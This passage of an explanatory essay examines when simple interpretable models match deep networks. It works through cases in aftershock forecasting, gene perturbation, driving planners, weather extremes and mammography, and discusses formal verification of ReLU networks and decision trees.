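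But PRAXIS compares trees only with other trees, and on the training data. A complete list of the best trees of depth five doesn't show that any of them can match a boosted model or a neural network on new cases. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) also note in *CASHomon Sets* that efficient ways to construct Rashomon sets exist for only a few classes of model. An organisation may therefore have good reason to believe that an accurate simple model exists but no practical way to find it.

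### What average accuracy hides

In the prison example, the coarse rule was two points less accurate overall than the best model, but every extra mistake concerned an older person with many offences. The rule predicted that all 200 people in that group would reoffend and was right for 45% of them, compared with 55% accuracy for the best model. The Rashomon set is defined by average loss, so a model in the set can still do badly on a particular group. Noise can also differ between groups. A simple rule that works well for noisy cases may be too crude for a small group whose outcomes are nearly certain, such as patients with a rare allergy to a drug.

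Equally accurate models can also treat individuals differently. Two models that are each wrong about a third of the people could in principle disagree about two-thirds of them. In the 2023 experiments, disagreement among models in the Rashomon set tended to rise with noise. The noise that makes simple models competitive therefore also makes the choice among them matter more to the people affected.

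### Can neural networks make a dent?

Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems" because they can't. Predicting loan default is a noisy problem, but in the 2026 credit benchmark the foundation model TabPFN-3 beat the best boosted trees on 13 of 14 datasets, by an average of 0.015 AUC. The gain is small but too consistent to attribute to chance.

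The theory doesn't rule out such gains. Noise limits accuracy, but nothing shows that earlier models had reached that limit. A simple model within ε of the best can also be slightly worse on every dataset. The four-step argument describes an analyst who fits a model to one table and simplifies it when it overfits. A tabular foundation model trains on other tables, so it may avoid some of that overfitting.

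TabPFN-3's larger lead over logistic regression is weaker evidence against Rudin, because she agrees that linear models are often too simple and recommends kinds of model that the benchmark left out. By a version of Hand's measure, logistic regression still achieved 81% of TabPFN-3's improvement over guessing, and boosted trees achieved 95%. Rudin's "can't" was too strong, but the theory supports the more modest claim that a simple model can often come close to the best one. The remaining difference of 0.015 may still matter to a lender with a million loans.

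## Do simpler methods hold up outside tables?

Simple methods have also matched or beaten deep networks on data that doesn't come in tables, but mainly where someone had first turned the raw data into a few meaningful quantities, such as the distance to a fault or the positions of nearby cars. In weather forecasting, learned models now beat physical ones on average, but researchers disagree about which predict record-breaking extremes better. No readable model comes close to a deep network on raw images.

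### Aftershocks

After a large earthquake, rescuers want to know where the aftershocks will strike. In 2018, a Harvard and Google team led by Phoebe DeVries trained a neural network to predict this. According to Scientific American, the team divided the area around each main shock into cells 5 kilometres to a side, and the network used the change in stress at each cell's centre to estimate whether the cell would have an aftershock. The network's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the classical stress measure.

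Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reached the same 0.85 with a logistic regression that had a single input, the sum of the sizes of the stress changes. The regression has two adjustable numbers and the network has 13,451. Stress also has to be estimated from uncertain assumptions about the rock, so they tried two more direct measurements instead:

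score = 10.18 − 2.32 × log₁₀(distance) + 1.16 × log₁₀(slip)

Distance is the number of metres from the cell to the ruptured part of the fault, and slip is the average number of metres the two sides moved past each other. This formula had an AUC of 0.86. With a slip of one metre, its score, converted in the usual way to a number between 0 and 1, is 0.71 for a cell 10 kilometres away and 0.19 for a cell 100 kilometres away. These scores are useful only for ranking cells, because the training data contained as many cells with aftershocks as without. In the test data, only 5.4% of the cells that scored above 0.5 had an aftershock, and the network did no better.

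DeVries and her colleagues had seen part of this themselves. Their abstract, reproduced by Harvard FAS Research Computing, reports that each of three simple stress measures explained more than 98% of the variation in the network's predictions. They credited machine learning with this insight, but Mignan and Broccardo point out that the same researchers had already scored about 0.85 with those measures in 2017, without a network.

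Deep learning may still help with other parts of the problem. Human Progress quotes a *Nature* report on three later papers in which deep models beat a conventional earthquake forecast, though only in limited situations.

### Gene perturbation

Biologists raise or lower the activity of genes to find out what they do. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which make about 200 million pairs, so nobody can test every pair. Several teams have trained deep models on data from millions of cells to try to predict the results of such experiments.

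*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven of these models with much simpler methods. In the main experiment, the models learned from cells in which researchers had raised the activity of one of 100 genes, or of one of 62 pairs. They then had to predict the effects of 62 other pairs. One of the simpler methods adds the separate effects of the two genes in a pair. If raising gene A changes the activity of a third gene by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale and raising gene B changes it by 0.5, the prediction for raising both is 1.5. All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than this method.

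Addition is hard to beat because genes seldom interact. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found a clear departure from the sum of the individual effects in only 5,035 of 124,000 cases, or 4%. Biologists most want to know about these cases, but addition cannot find any of them. The deep models were no better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change.

In a second experiment, the deep models had to predict the effects of single genes that were missing from the training data. None consistently beat a linear model, or even the average effect of all the genes in the training data. A linear model trained on similar experiments in another type of cell did best. The team asked the deep models' developers to check its code, which makes it less likely that the deep models did poorly because the team used them incorrectly. All four datasets came from cancer cells, so the results may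 not hold for other cells.

Other teams have reached similar conclusions. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the best deep models with a simple baseline. *Systema* found that plain averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets. A more recent review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, cites newer benchmarks in which the deep models do better on other measures, and considers the question open. Whether simpler methods hold up therefore depends largely on which measure suits the intended use.

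### Driving by rules

A driverless car has to perceive the road and everything on it, then plan where to drive and how fast. nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, tests only the planning. It gives each planner a detailed map and the exact position and speed of everything nearby.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that a car-following rule more than twenty years old drove better on nuPlan than every learned planner they tried. The rule is

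acceleration = a × [1 − (speed / target speed)^δ − (desired gap / actual gap)²]

where an engineer chooses a, the maximum acceleration, and δ. On an open road the car speeds up until it nears its target speed. When the car in front is closer than the desired gap, the last term exceeds 1 and the car brakes.

The team then built a better planner, PDM-Closed, from this rule. It applies the rule at five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates the 15 resulting paths for four seconds and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If even that path leads to a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop. In traffic that reacts to the car, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100, compared with 77 for the original rule and 72 for the best learned planner.

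A version of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. The winning entry contained a neural network because the challenge also rewarded predicting the path that a human driver had taken over eight seconds. But the network adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, and the simulator's steering uses only the first two seconds, so the rules alone determined how the car drove.

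The test suited PDM-Closed in two ways. PDM-Closed scores paths in much the same way as nuPlan does, and the other cars in the simulation follow the same rule that it is built on. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced those cars with cars driven by learned models that behave more like human drivers, and report that the strengths of learned planners are clearer in this setting.

Some learned planners have since overtaken PDM-Closed on the original test. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, list these scores in reactive traffic, along with scores on interPlan, a test of unusual situations with a lot of interaction between vehicles:

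| Planner | How it works | nuPlan | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive | Learned from human driving | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by driving among copies of itself | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive* | FlowDrive with added rules | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Chooses between PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* | 94.2 | 54.1 |

*TerraZero* (2026), another planner trained entirely by driving among copies of itself, also outscored the earlier leaders. FlowDrive, which imitates human drivers, remains well behind PDM-Closed. Rule-based planners have also improved, and the one in *RAD-LAD* (2026) significantly outperforms PDM-Closed. A system that combines both approaches has the highest score in the table, and its lead is much larger on interPlan than on ordinary traffic.

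All these planners had perfect information about their surroundings, which no real car has. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested textbook planners with imperfect information. It kept the perception of UniAD, a neural network that turns camera images into a driving path, and replaced only the planner. Sixteen hand-written planners were run this way in a photorealistic simulator, without being tuned for it. Nine scored higher than UniAD's learned planner and seven lower. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car in the way, UniAD's planner hit it 31 times and the best textbook planner hit it 13 times. The textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steered at the vehicle.

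Picking the best of 16 planners after the test somewhat overstates the winner's gain, but the runner-up gained almost as much. A newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. Every textbook planner in this test depended on a deep network to find the cars and the road.

### Where weak baselines come from

In each of these cases, researchers had believed that deep learning was ahead because they had compared it with baselines that were too weak. The aftershock network looked like a breakthrough when compared with a measure that had an AUC of 0.58, but it would have only tied with the measures from 2017.

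Sometimes the simple method is set up badly. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined the study that introduced scGPT, one of the seven gene models. That study's linear model, used for comparison, appears to have predicted no change for every gene missing from the training data, which made it easy to beat. In other cases, the simple method lacks an obvious piece of information. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) found that a neural network beat a linear model at forecasting weekly earthquakes on a map. The network's advantage disappeared once the linear model had a separate starting level for each map square to account for places where earthquakes are common.

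Comparisons often include no simple method. Dauner and colleagues complained in 2023 that most work on learned planners compared them only with one another, and Look found this was still true in 2026. A researcher who may spend months improving a new model has little incentive to spend even a week improving a simple baseline.

The measure used can also rank planners in the wrong order. Many driving studies score a planner by how closely its path matches a human's, without letting it drive. On nuPlan, a small network that did little more than extend the car's motion along the lane scored 86 on this measure, and PDM-Closed scored 42. When the two planners had to drive, the network, which drifts off the road, scored 54 and PDM-Closed scored 92.

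### Weather, the mixed case

Physical weather models use a supercomputer to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Their core equations are known physics that a meteorologist can check, although the models are not simple. Learned models such as Google's GraphCast are deep networks trained on decades of past weather. They produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor.

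*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models with HRES, the high-resolution physical forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. Over the whole of 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors. But in the roughly 249,000 cases where heat, cold or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast range. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft limit.

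*New University of Chicago Study Tests How Well AI Can Forecast* describes a more direct experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained a learned model on data without any hurricanes of Category 3 or above. When given the conditions that had led to a Category 5 hurricane, the model often forecast a Category 2. But learned models don't always fail on unprecedented events. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the extreme rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well, and suggest that it may have learned from similar storms in other regions.

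In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison with HRES was unfair. Those learned models were trained to minimise squared error, and the forecast that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C and the record is 40°C. The average is 39°C, so the model forecasts no record even though there is a 50% chance of one. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so it would forecast either 36°C or 42°C.

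Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which are sets of 50 or more forecasts that together represent the range of possible outcomes. They compared ensembles from two newer learned models with ECMWF's physical ensemble, both before and after a simple statistical correction to the physical ensemble. The table shows results for temperatures over land in 2022, and its first two rows are for forecasts three days ahead.

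| | Physical ensemble | Physical, corrected | WeatherGen (learned) | WeatherNext2 (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall improvement on the physical ensemble | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in predicting whether a heat record falls | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The correction is a short formula fitted separately for each place and forecast range. It multiplies the ensemble's average by one number, adds another, and allows for the season and for how much the forecasts differ. It achieved more than half of WeatherNext2's improvement and completely missed heat records about as rarely as the learned models did. The uncorrected ensemble alone would have been a weak baseline for the learned models. But the correction predicted too many records.

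The learned models' advantage depends partly on which temperature data the forecasts are checked against. ECMWF has two standard reconstructions of past temperatures. One contains about 796,000 heat records for 2022 and the other about 623,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. The table uses the first. With the second, the learned models lost much of their lead, and at some hours the physical ensemble predicted records better. When checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models were again better, by 7% to 19%. Even so, about half of the stations' records were above every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical one.

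*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the older type of learned model. It applied the same statistical treatment to each model's single forecasts before comparing them. After this treatment, GraphCast and FuXi, two of the three models that Zhang and colleagues had tested, gave the most informative forecasts of extreme weather in most settings.

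For heat, the evidence now favours the learned models, but Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable, and they leave open whether the result extends to rarer events such as tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind says in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that its forecasts can give an extra day of warning. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a University at Albany team tested the company's model on 385 cyclones and found that it beat the official US hurricane models one to five days ahead. The team also found that it tended to underestimate how strong a storm could become, an error that a coastal town would need to know about when deciding whether to evacuate.

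### Mammograms and street scenes

Deep networks have their clearest advantage with images. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this procedure or screening with AI support. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

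The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The paper focuses on interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Screening with AI support also found a larger share of all cancers than standard screening, which found 73.8%. epocrates adds that both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women and that AI support reduced the radiologists' workload.

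ecancer describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, however, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The trial's own conclusion on this point is more modest: AI support was no worse than a second radiologist. It also tested AI together with radiologists, so it says little about what the network could do alone.

The trial had no interpretable model to compare with, because none reads mammograms this well. The closest alternative was an older generation of computer aids, which relied largely on hand-designed image features. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues found that these aids did not improve US radiologists' accuracy.

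Driverless cars also depend on deep networks. They must recognise a cyclist at dusk, a child half hidden by a parked van or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues found that over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's driverless taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same cities. The researchers work for Waymo. Their comparison also covers the whole car, including its laser sensors and planning software, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit is due to deep learning. But no car without learned perception has a comparable record on city streets.

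### Why pixels resist short rules

A column in a table, such as a patient's age, is meaningful by itself, but a single pixel of a mammogram is almost meaningless because the same shade of grey can belong to a tumour or to healthy tissue. The information is in the pattern of pixels, which can appear anywhere in the image, at any size and angle.

A picture with two pixels is enough to show the difficulty. Each pixel is black or white, and the task is to detect an edge, meaning that the two pixels differ. An additive model gives each pixel a score and adds them:

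score(black, white) + score(white, black) = score(black, black) + score(white, white)

Both sides contain the same four numbers, so they are equal whatever scores the model uses. This means the two pictures with an edge can't both score higher than the two without. Adding a term for the pair of pixels would solve this, but an image with ten million pixels has about 50 trillion pairs, and a tumour involves thousands of pixels at once. A deep network handles this by detecting edges in its first layers, combining them into shapes in later ones, and using the same detectors everywhere in the image.

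Simpler methods have similar trouble with sound and language. Two people saying the same word produce quite different sound waves. "The scan shows a tumour" and "the scan shows no tumour" differ by one short word, and rules about individual words would struggle with "we could not rule out a tumour". These tasks are also nearly noise-free, so a better model can gain a lot of accuracy.

### Networks with readable parts

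Some researchers, Rudin among them, have tried to make image networks readable instead of replacing them. In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Rudin and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, a part-prototype network. It first converts each patch of an image into a list of numbers, as other networks do. It then compares the patches with stored examples from training images, such as the red head of a particular woodpecker, and records the best match for each example. The score for a species is a weighted sum:

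score = w₁ × (best match with example 1) + w₂ × (best match with example 2) + …

A user can see which parts of the bird ProtoPNet matched with which examples, and how much each match counted. On a standard test with 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same design.

A concept bottleneck network, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, instead uses features that people have defined, such as wing colour or the narrowing of a knee joint. One network estimates these features, and a second, usually simpler model makes the prediction from those estimates. On the same birds, its error rate was about 20%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, it was at least as accurate as a standard network. A doctor who disagrees with one of the estimates can correct it and see how the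 prediction changes. But someone first has to label the features in the training images, and the bird model needed 112 features.

The parts of an interpretable image model don't always represent what they seem to. ProtoPNet measures similarity between lists of numbers that the network computed, just as tabular foundation models do when they compare patients. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that changes a person can hardly see, such as those from compressing an image file, can alter which patches ProtoPNet rates as similar. The same year, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues found that a concept network's estimate of a feature may depend on parts of the image unrelated to that feature.

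Concept estimates can also carry hidden information. If the network rates a wing as 0.83 blue, the second model may use the exact figure as a code for something else about the bird. Koh and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they trained the network first and the second model afterwards, rather than both together, there was less opportunity for such codes, and the error rate on birds rose from about 20% to 24%.

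A concept network identifies features and then adds up a score, much as EEG reviewers identify features and the 2HELPS2B scorecard adds up the points. Anyone can check the addition in either case. A reviewer who reports discharges at 2.5 per second can also point to them on the recording and defend the reading to a colleague, but a hospital can test the network's readings only by comparing them with people's readings.

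## What can be proved about a simple model but not about a deep network?

A person can prove by hand that a small decision tree or an additive model meets certain requirements for every possible input. Software can now do the same for neural networks with a few hundred units, and sometimes for larger ones. Large tree ensembles are also hard to verify, so small trees and additive models have an advantage that not every alternative to deep learning shares. Nobody can prove that a model meets a requirement they can't state precisely, such as recognising every pedestrian.

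### What testing can't show

Proofs matter because tests alone can't establish very low failure rates. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system's failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through 3/p independent trials without a failure is about e⁻³, or 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3/p trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, that means about 3,000 trials, which is often practical.

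Civil aircraft must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The standard is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

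Running many copies at once doesn't shorten testing enough, as Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

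Littlewood and Strigini argue that if all we know about a system is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, we should give it only even odds of running for another 1,000. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is another long run without failures.

The same difficulty arises with cars on a smaller scale. The United States has a little over 10 fatal crashes per billion miles driven, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A driverless car would have to drive nearly 300 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone could conclude with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower. That is about five times the distance in the Waymo study, which supported firm conclusions about injuries because they are much more common than deaths.

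This arithmetic is the same for a scorecard and a deep network, but people can find out more about how a scorecard works. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that aircraft makers test their software and also examine how it works and why it should be free of faults. If that examination justifies 95% confidence that the software has no faults, then n hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10n more. An airline that needs 100,000 safe hours in the first year would then need only 10,000 hours of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an examination infeasible for deep networks, because nobody understands their internal workings in enough detail.

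One objection is that software doesn't have to be this reliable from the start if people repair faults as they find them. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can't establish the failure rates that avionics requires. But Bloomfield and Rushby describe a model of Bishop's in which such repairs make a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. This is a good reason to investigate every failure, but a repair comes too late to protect the passengers on the flight that reveals the fault.

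### Checking a tree and a curve

The following invented tree estimates the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate within a day. It has five endpoints, or leaves:

| Leaf | Breaths per minute | Other conditions | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 25 | Under 70 years old | 2% |
| B | Under 25 | 70 or older | 9% |
| C | 25 or more | Blood pressure under 100 | 30% |
| D | 25 or more | Blood pressure 100 or more, under 50 years old | 6% |
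| E | 25 or more | Blood pressure 100 or more, 50 or older | 12% |

The hospital wants to be sure that a patient's predicted risk never falls when the breathing rate rises and everything else stays the same. The tree tests breathing rate only once, so the only moves to check are those from A or B to C, D or E. From A, the risk rises from 2% to 30%, 6% or 12%. From B, it rises from 9% to 30% or 12%. A move from B to D would lower the risk from 9% to 6%, but no patient can make it, because B requires an age of at least 70 and D requires an age under 50. The property therefore holds for every possible patient, including those unlike anyone in the data.

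If leaf E had a risk of 8%, the check would fail and produce a counterexample. The predicted risk for a 75-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 would fall from 9% to 8% when the breathing rate rose from 24 to 25. The hospital could then correct the tree or reject it.

A program can check any single tree this way by comparing every pair of leaves. A tree with 1,000 leaves has about 500,000 pairs, which a computer can compare in seconds.

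In an additive model, the check is even simpler. Changing the breathing rate changes only one term of the sum, so the property holds exactly when the curve for breathing rate never goes down. In an explainable boosting machine, this curve is a step function, so a person can check it by looking at the plot, or a program can compare each step with the one before.

Terms for pairs of inputs complicate the check only slightly. Suppose the model also has a term that pairs breathing rate with age. At each step up in breathing rate, the program adds the change in the main curve to the change in the paired term, and repeats this for every age band. With 200 steps and 50 age bands, that is about 10,000 sums. If the model also pairs breathing rate with blood pressure, the program finds the worst change in each paired term separately and adds the results, because age and blood pressure can vary independently.

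Proving properties of the 2HELPS2B seizure scorecard requires no sophisticated method, because its six yes-or-no items allow at most 64 combinations of answers, and the full list fits on two pages.

### Units that switch on and off

Most neural networks that researchers try to verify consist of units called ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs max(0, sum), so it is "off" when the sum is negative and "on" otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find its highest and lowest values. Verification is hard because different inputs switch on different units.

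A network with one input and two units shows how verification works:

output = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. A quick method bounds each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output can't exceed 2 − 0 = 2. That bound is too loose to prove the requirement, because the first unit can't be at its highest while the second is at its lowest.

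Splitting the problem into two cases proves that the output never exceeds 1, as required. If the second unit is off, x is at most 1 and the output equals x, so the output is also at most 1. If the second unit is on, the output is x − (x − 1) = 1.

Checking every combination of on and off units takes a minute when there are two units, but with 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Many of them are impossible or make no difference, and a good verifier can rule out large groups of them at once, but it isn't guaranteed to.

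In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is quick to check once someone has found it, but no known method is fast at finding one, or ruling one out, in every case. The proof works because a network can encode a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and the task is to satisfy all of them at once. For each clause, one unit can compute

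max(0, 1 − number of conditions met)

This is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network then outputs 1 minus the sum of these units, which reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Anyone who can always tell whether the output can reach 1 can therefore solve the puzzle. (Extra units rule out inputs between 0 and 1.)

Katz and colleagues also introduced Reluplex, which delays splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex algorithm, a classic method for solving systems of linear constraints. Reluplex treats each unit's input sum and its output as separate quantities that may be temporarily inconsistent. It searches for values that meet the linear constraints, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. Reluplex splits a unit into its on and off cases only after that unit has needed repair several times. If it finds values with no inconsistencies left, they are a counterexample,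 and if every case leads to a contradiction, the property holds.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. An early version stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern because computers on aircraft are limited. Researchers compressed the table into 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. This made verification much harder, because a program can check a table entry by entry but can't do the same with a network.

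Each network has 300 units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and chooses the one with the lowest score. One of the properties is that it must not choose "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is almost straight ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and approaching fast.

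The standard test has ten such properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. In the early studies, some checks took days and others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools completed all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

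Much of this progress comes from case-splitting. The competition included a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries to bound the output without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, but it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples.

The 47 failures also show why the checks are worth doing. A counterexample could be a single combination of angle and speed that ordinary testing would probably miss. A program can find it, and developers can then retrain the network or restrict its use. Some properties of deep networks of this size can now be proved.

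### How far verification reaches

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools, and the 2026 edition ranked 13. The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both years. It combines the two steps from the small example, bounding the units and splitting cases, and runs them on a graphics processor. In 2026 it settled 94% of the 3,373 checks in the main track, meaning that it either proved the property or found a counterexample. Nearly a third of those checks, however, were on sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 adjustable numbers. Its results on some of the other tests were:

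| What the network does | Adjustable numbers | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises drones how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicts how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Recognises digits and simple objects | 575,000–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Recognises 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |

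The last test deliberately leaves out the easiest checks, so the tool would settle a larger share of ordinary checks. But these networks are tiny compared with the ones people use. The largest network in the competition has 138 million adjustable numbers, and some of the checks on it allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers, a modern type of image network, had to be shrunk to about 70,000 adjustable numbers and are right only about 60% of the time.

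The properties are also narrower than the one the hospital proved about its tree. The developers of the aircraft-part network wanted its prediction to move in the right direction as a part wears, but their checks cover only limited changes around particular data points. To prove such a property everywhere, a tool has to compare two runs of the same network on different inputs. The competition's standard format could not express such comparisons directly until a new version in 2026, when the organisers added 50 checks of this kind on the collision-avoidance networks.

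Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the resulting networks are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one that sorts small photos into ten classes and is right 83.5% of the time, whereas ordinary networks exceed 95% on the same photos. For 66.0% of the photos, the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the network gives the right answer even if every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 was right 57.2% of the time, and the proof succeeded for 35.5% of the photos.

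Verifiers are also complicated programs that make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place, 58 from another and one from the winner. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Many verifiers also use exact arithmetic in their proofs, while a computer running the network rounds numbers at every step. An output proved to be below a limit can therefore end up slightly above it in use.

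The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check, whereas a doctor can already check the five-leaf tree without a program.

### Questions that stay hard

Pablo Barceló and colleagues asked in 2020 whether computer science supports the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. They worked out how hard it is to answer several questions about a model's decision exactly. In the table, "easy" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" means no known method achieves this in every case. Every input to the models is a yes-or-no fact.

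| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few facts would have to change to reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these particular facts settle the decision, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If some facts are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to a "yes"? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

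In a linear model, it is easy to find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision, because each fact contributes a fixed amount. If a loan applicant is 5 points short and the possible changes are worth 4, 2 and 1 points, adding the largest first shows that the applicant needs two changes. In a deep network, the effect of one change can depend on all the others, so finding the fewest may require trying many combinations.

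Trees and linear models each have a question that is hard to answer, so neither is easier to analyse in every respect. The last question becomes easy for a scorecard with small whole-number points, because a program only has to count the combinations that give each total. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that shallow networks are easier to analyse than deep ones.

These results describe the worst case as models grow. They imply that no method can verify every network quickly, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. But some networks, such as the collision-avoidance networks, are not hard to verify.

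Gradient-boosted trees have the same problem as networks, even though each tree is easy to check, because they can also encode the logic puzzle. A small tree can output 1 if a clause holds and 0 if it fails, so the sum of the trees equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. Alex Kantchelian and colleagues published a proof based on this puzzle in 2016. The earlier example had 200 trees of depth 4. Each tree has up to 16 leaves, which gives up to 16²⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 10²⁴⁰. Most are impossible, but a verifier has to establish which ones.

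Some properties are easier to build in than to check afterwards. Common boosting programs can ensure that no tree's output falls when a chosen input rises, so the sum of the trees never falls either. Networks can have this guarantee too, for example if none of their weights is negative. A hospital that only needs predicted risk never to fall as one measurement rises can therefore still use boosted trees or a network. Simple models have a larger advantage when someone adds a requirement after the model is finished, or when several requirements apply together.

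### Requirements that nobody can write down

A proof covers only the stated property and the stated range of inputs. The property for approaching aircraft covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, so proving it guarantees nothing at 1,400 feet.

With images, the problem is more basic. Proving that a car brakes for pedestrians requires a formal definition of which combinations of pixels are pedestrians, and nobody has one. If someone could write one, the car could use it directly and would not need a network to recognise people.

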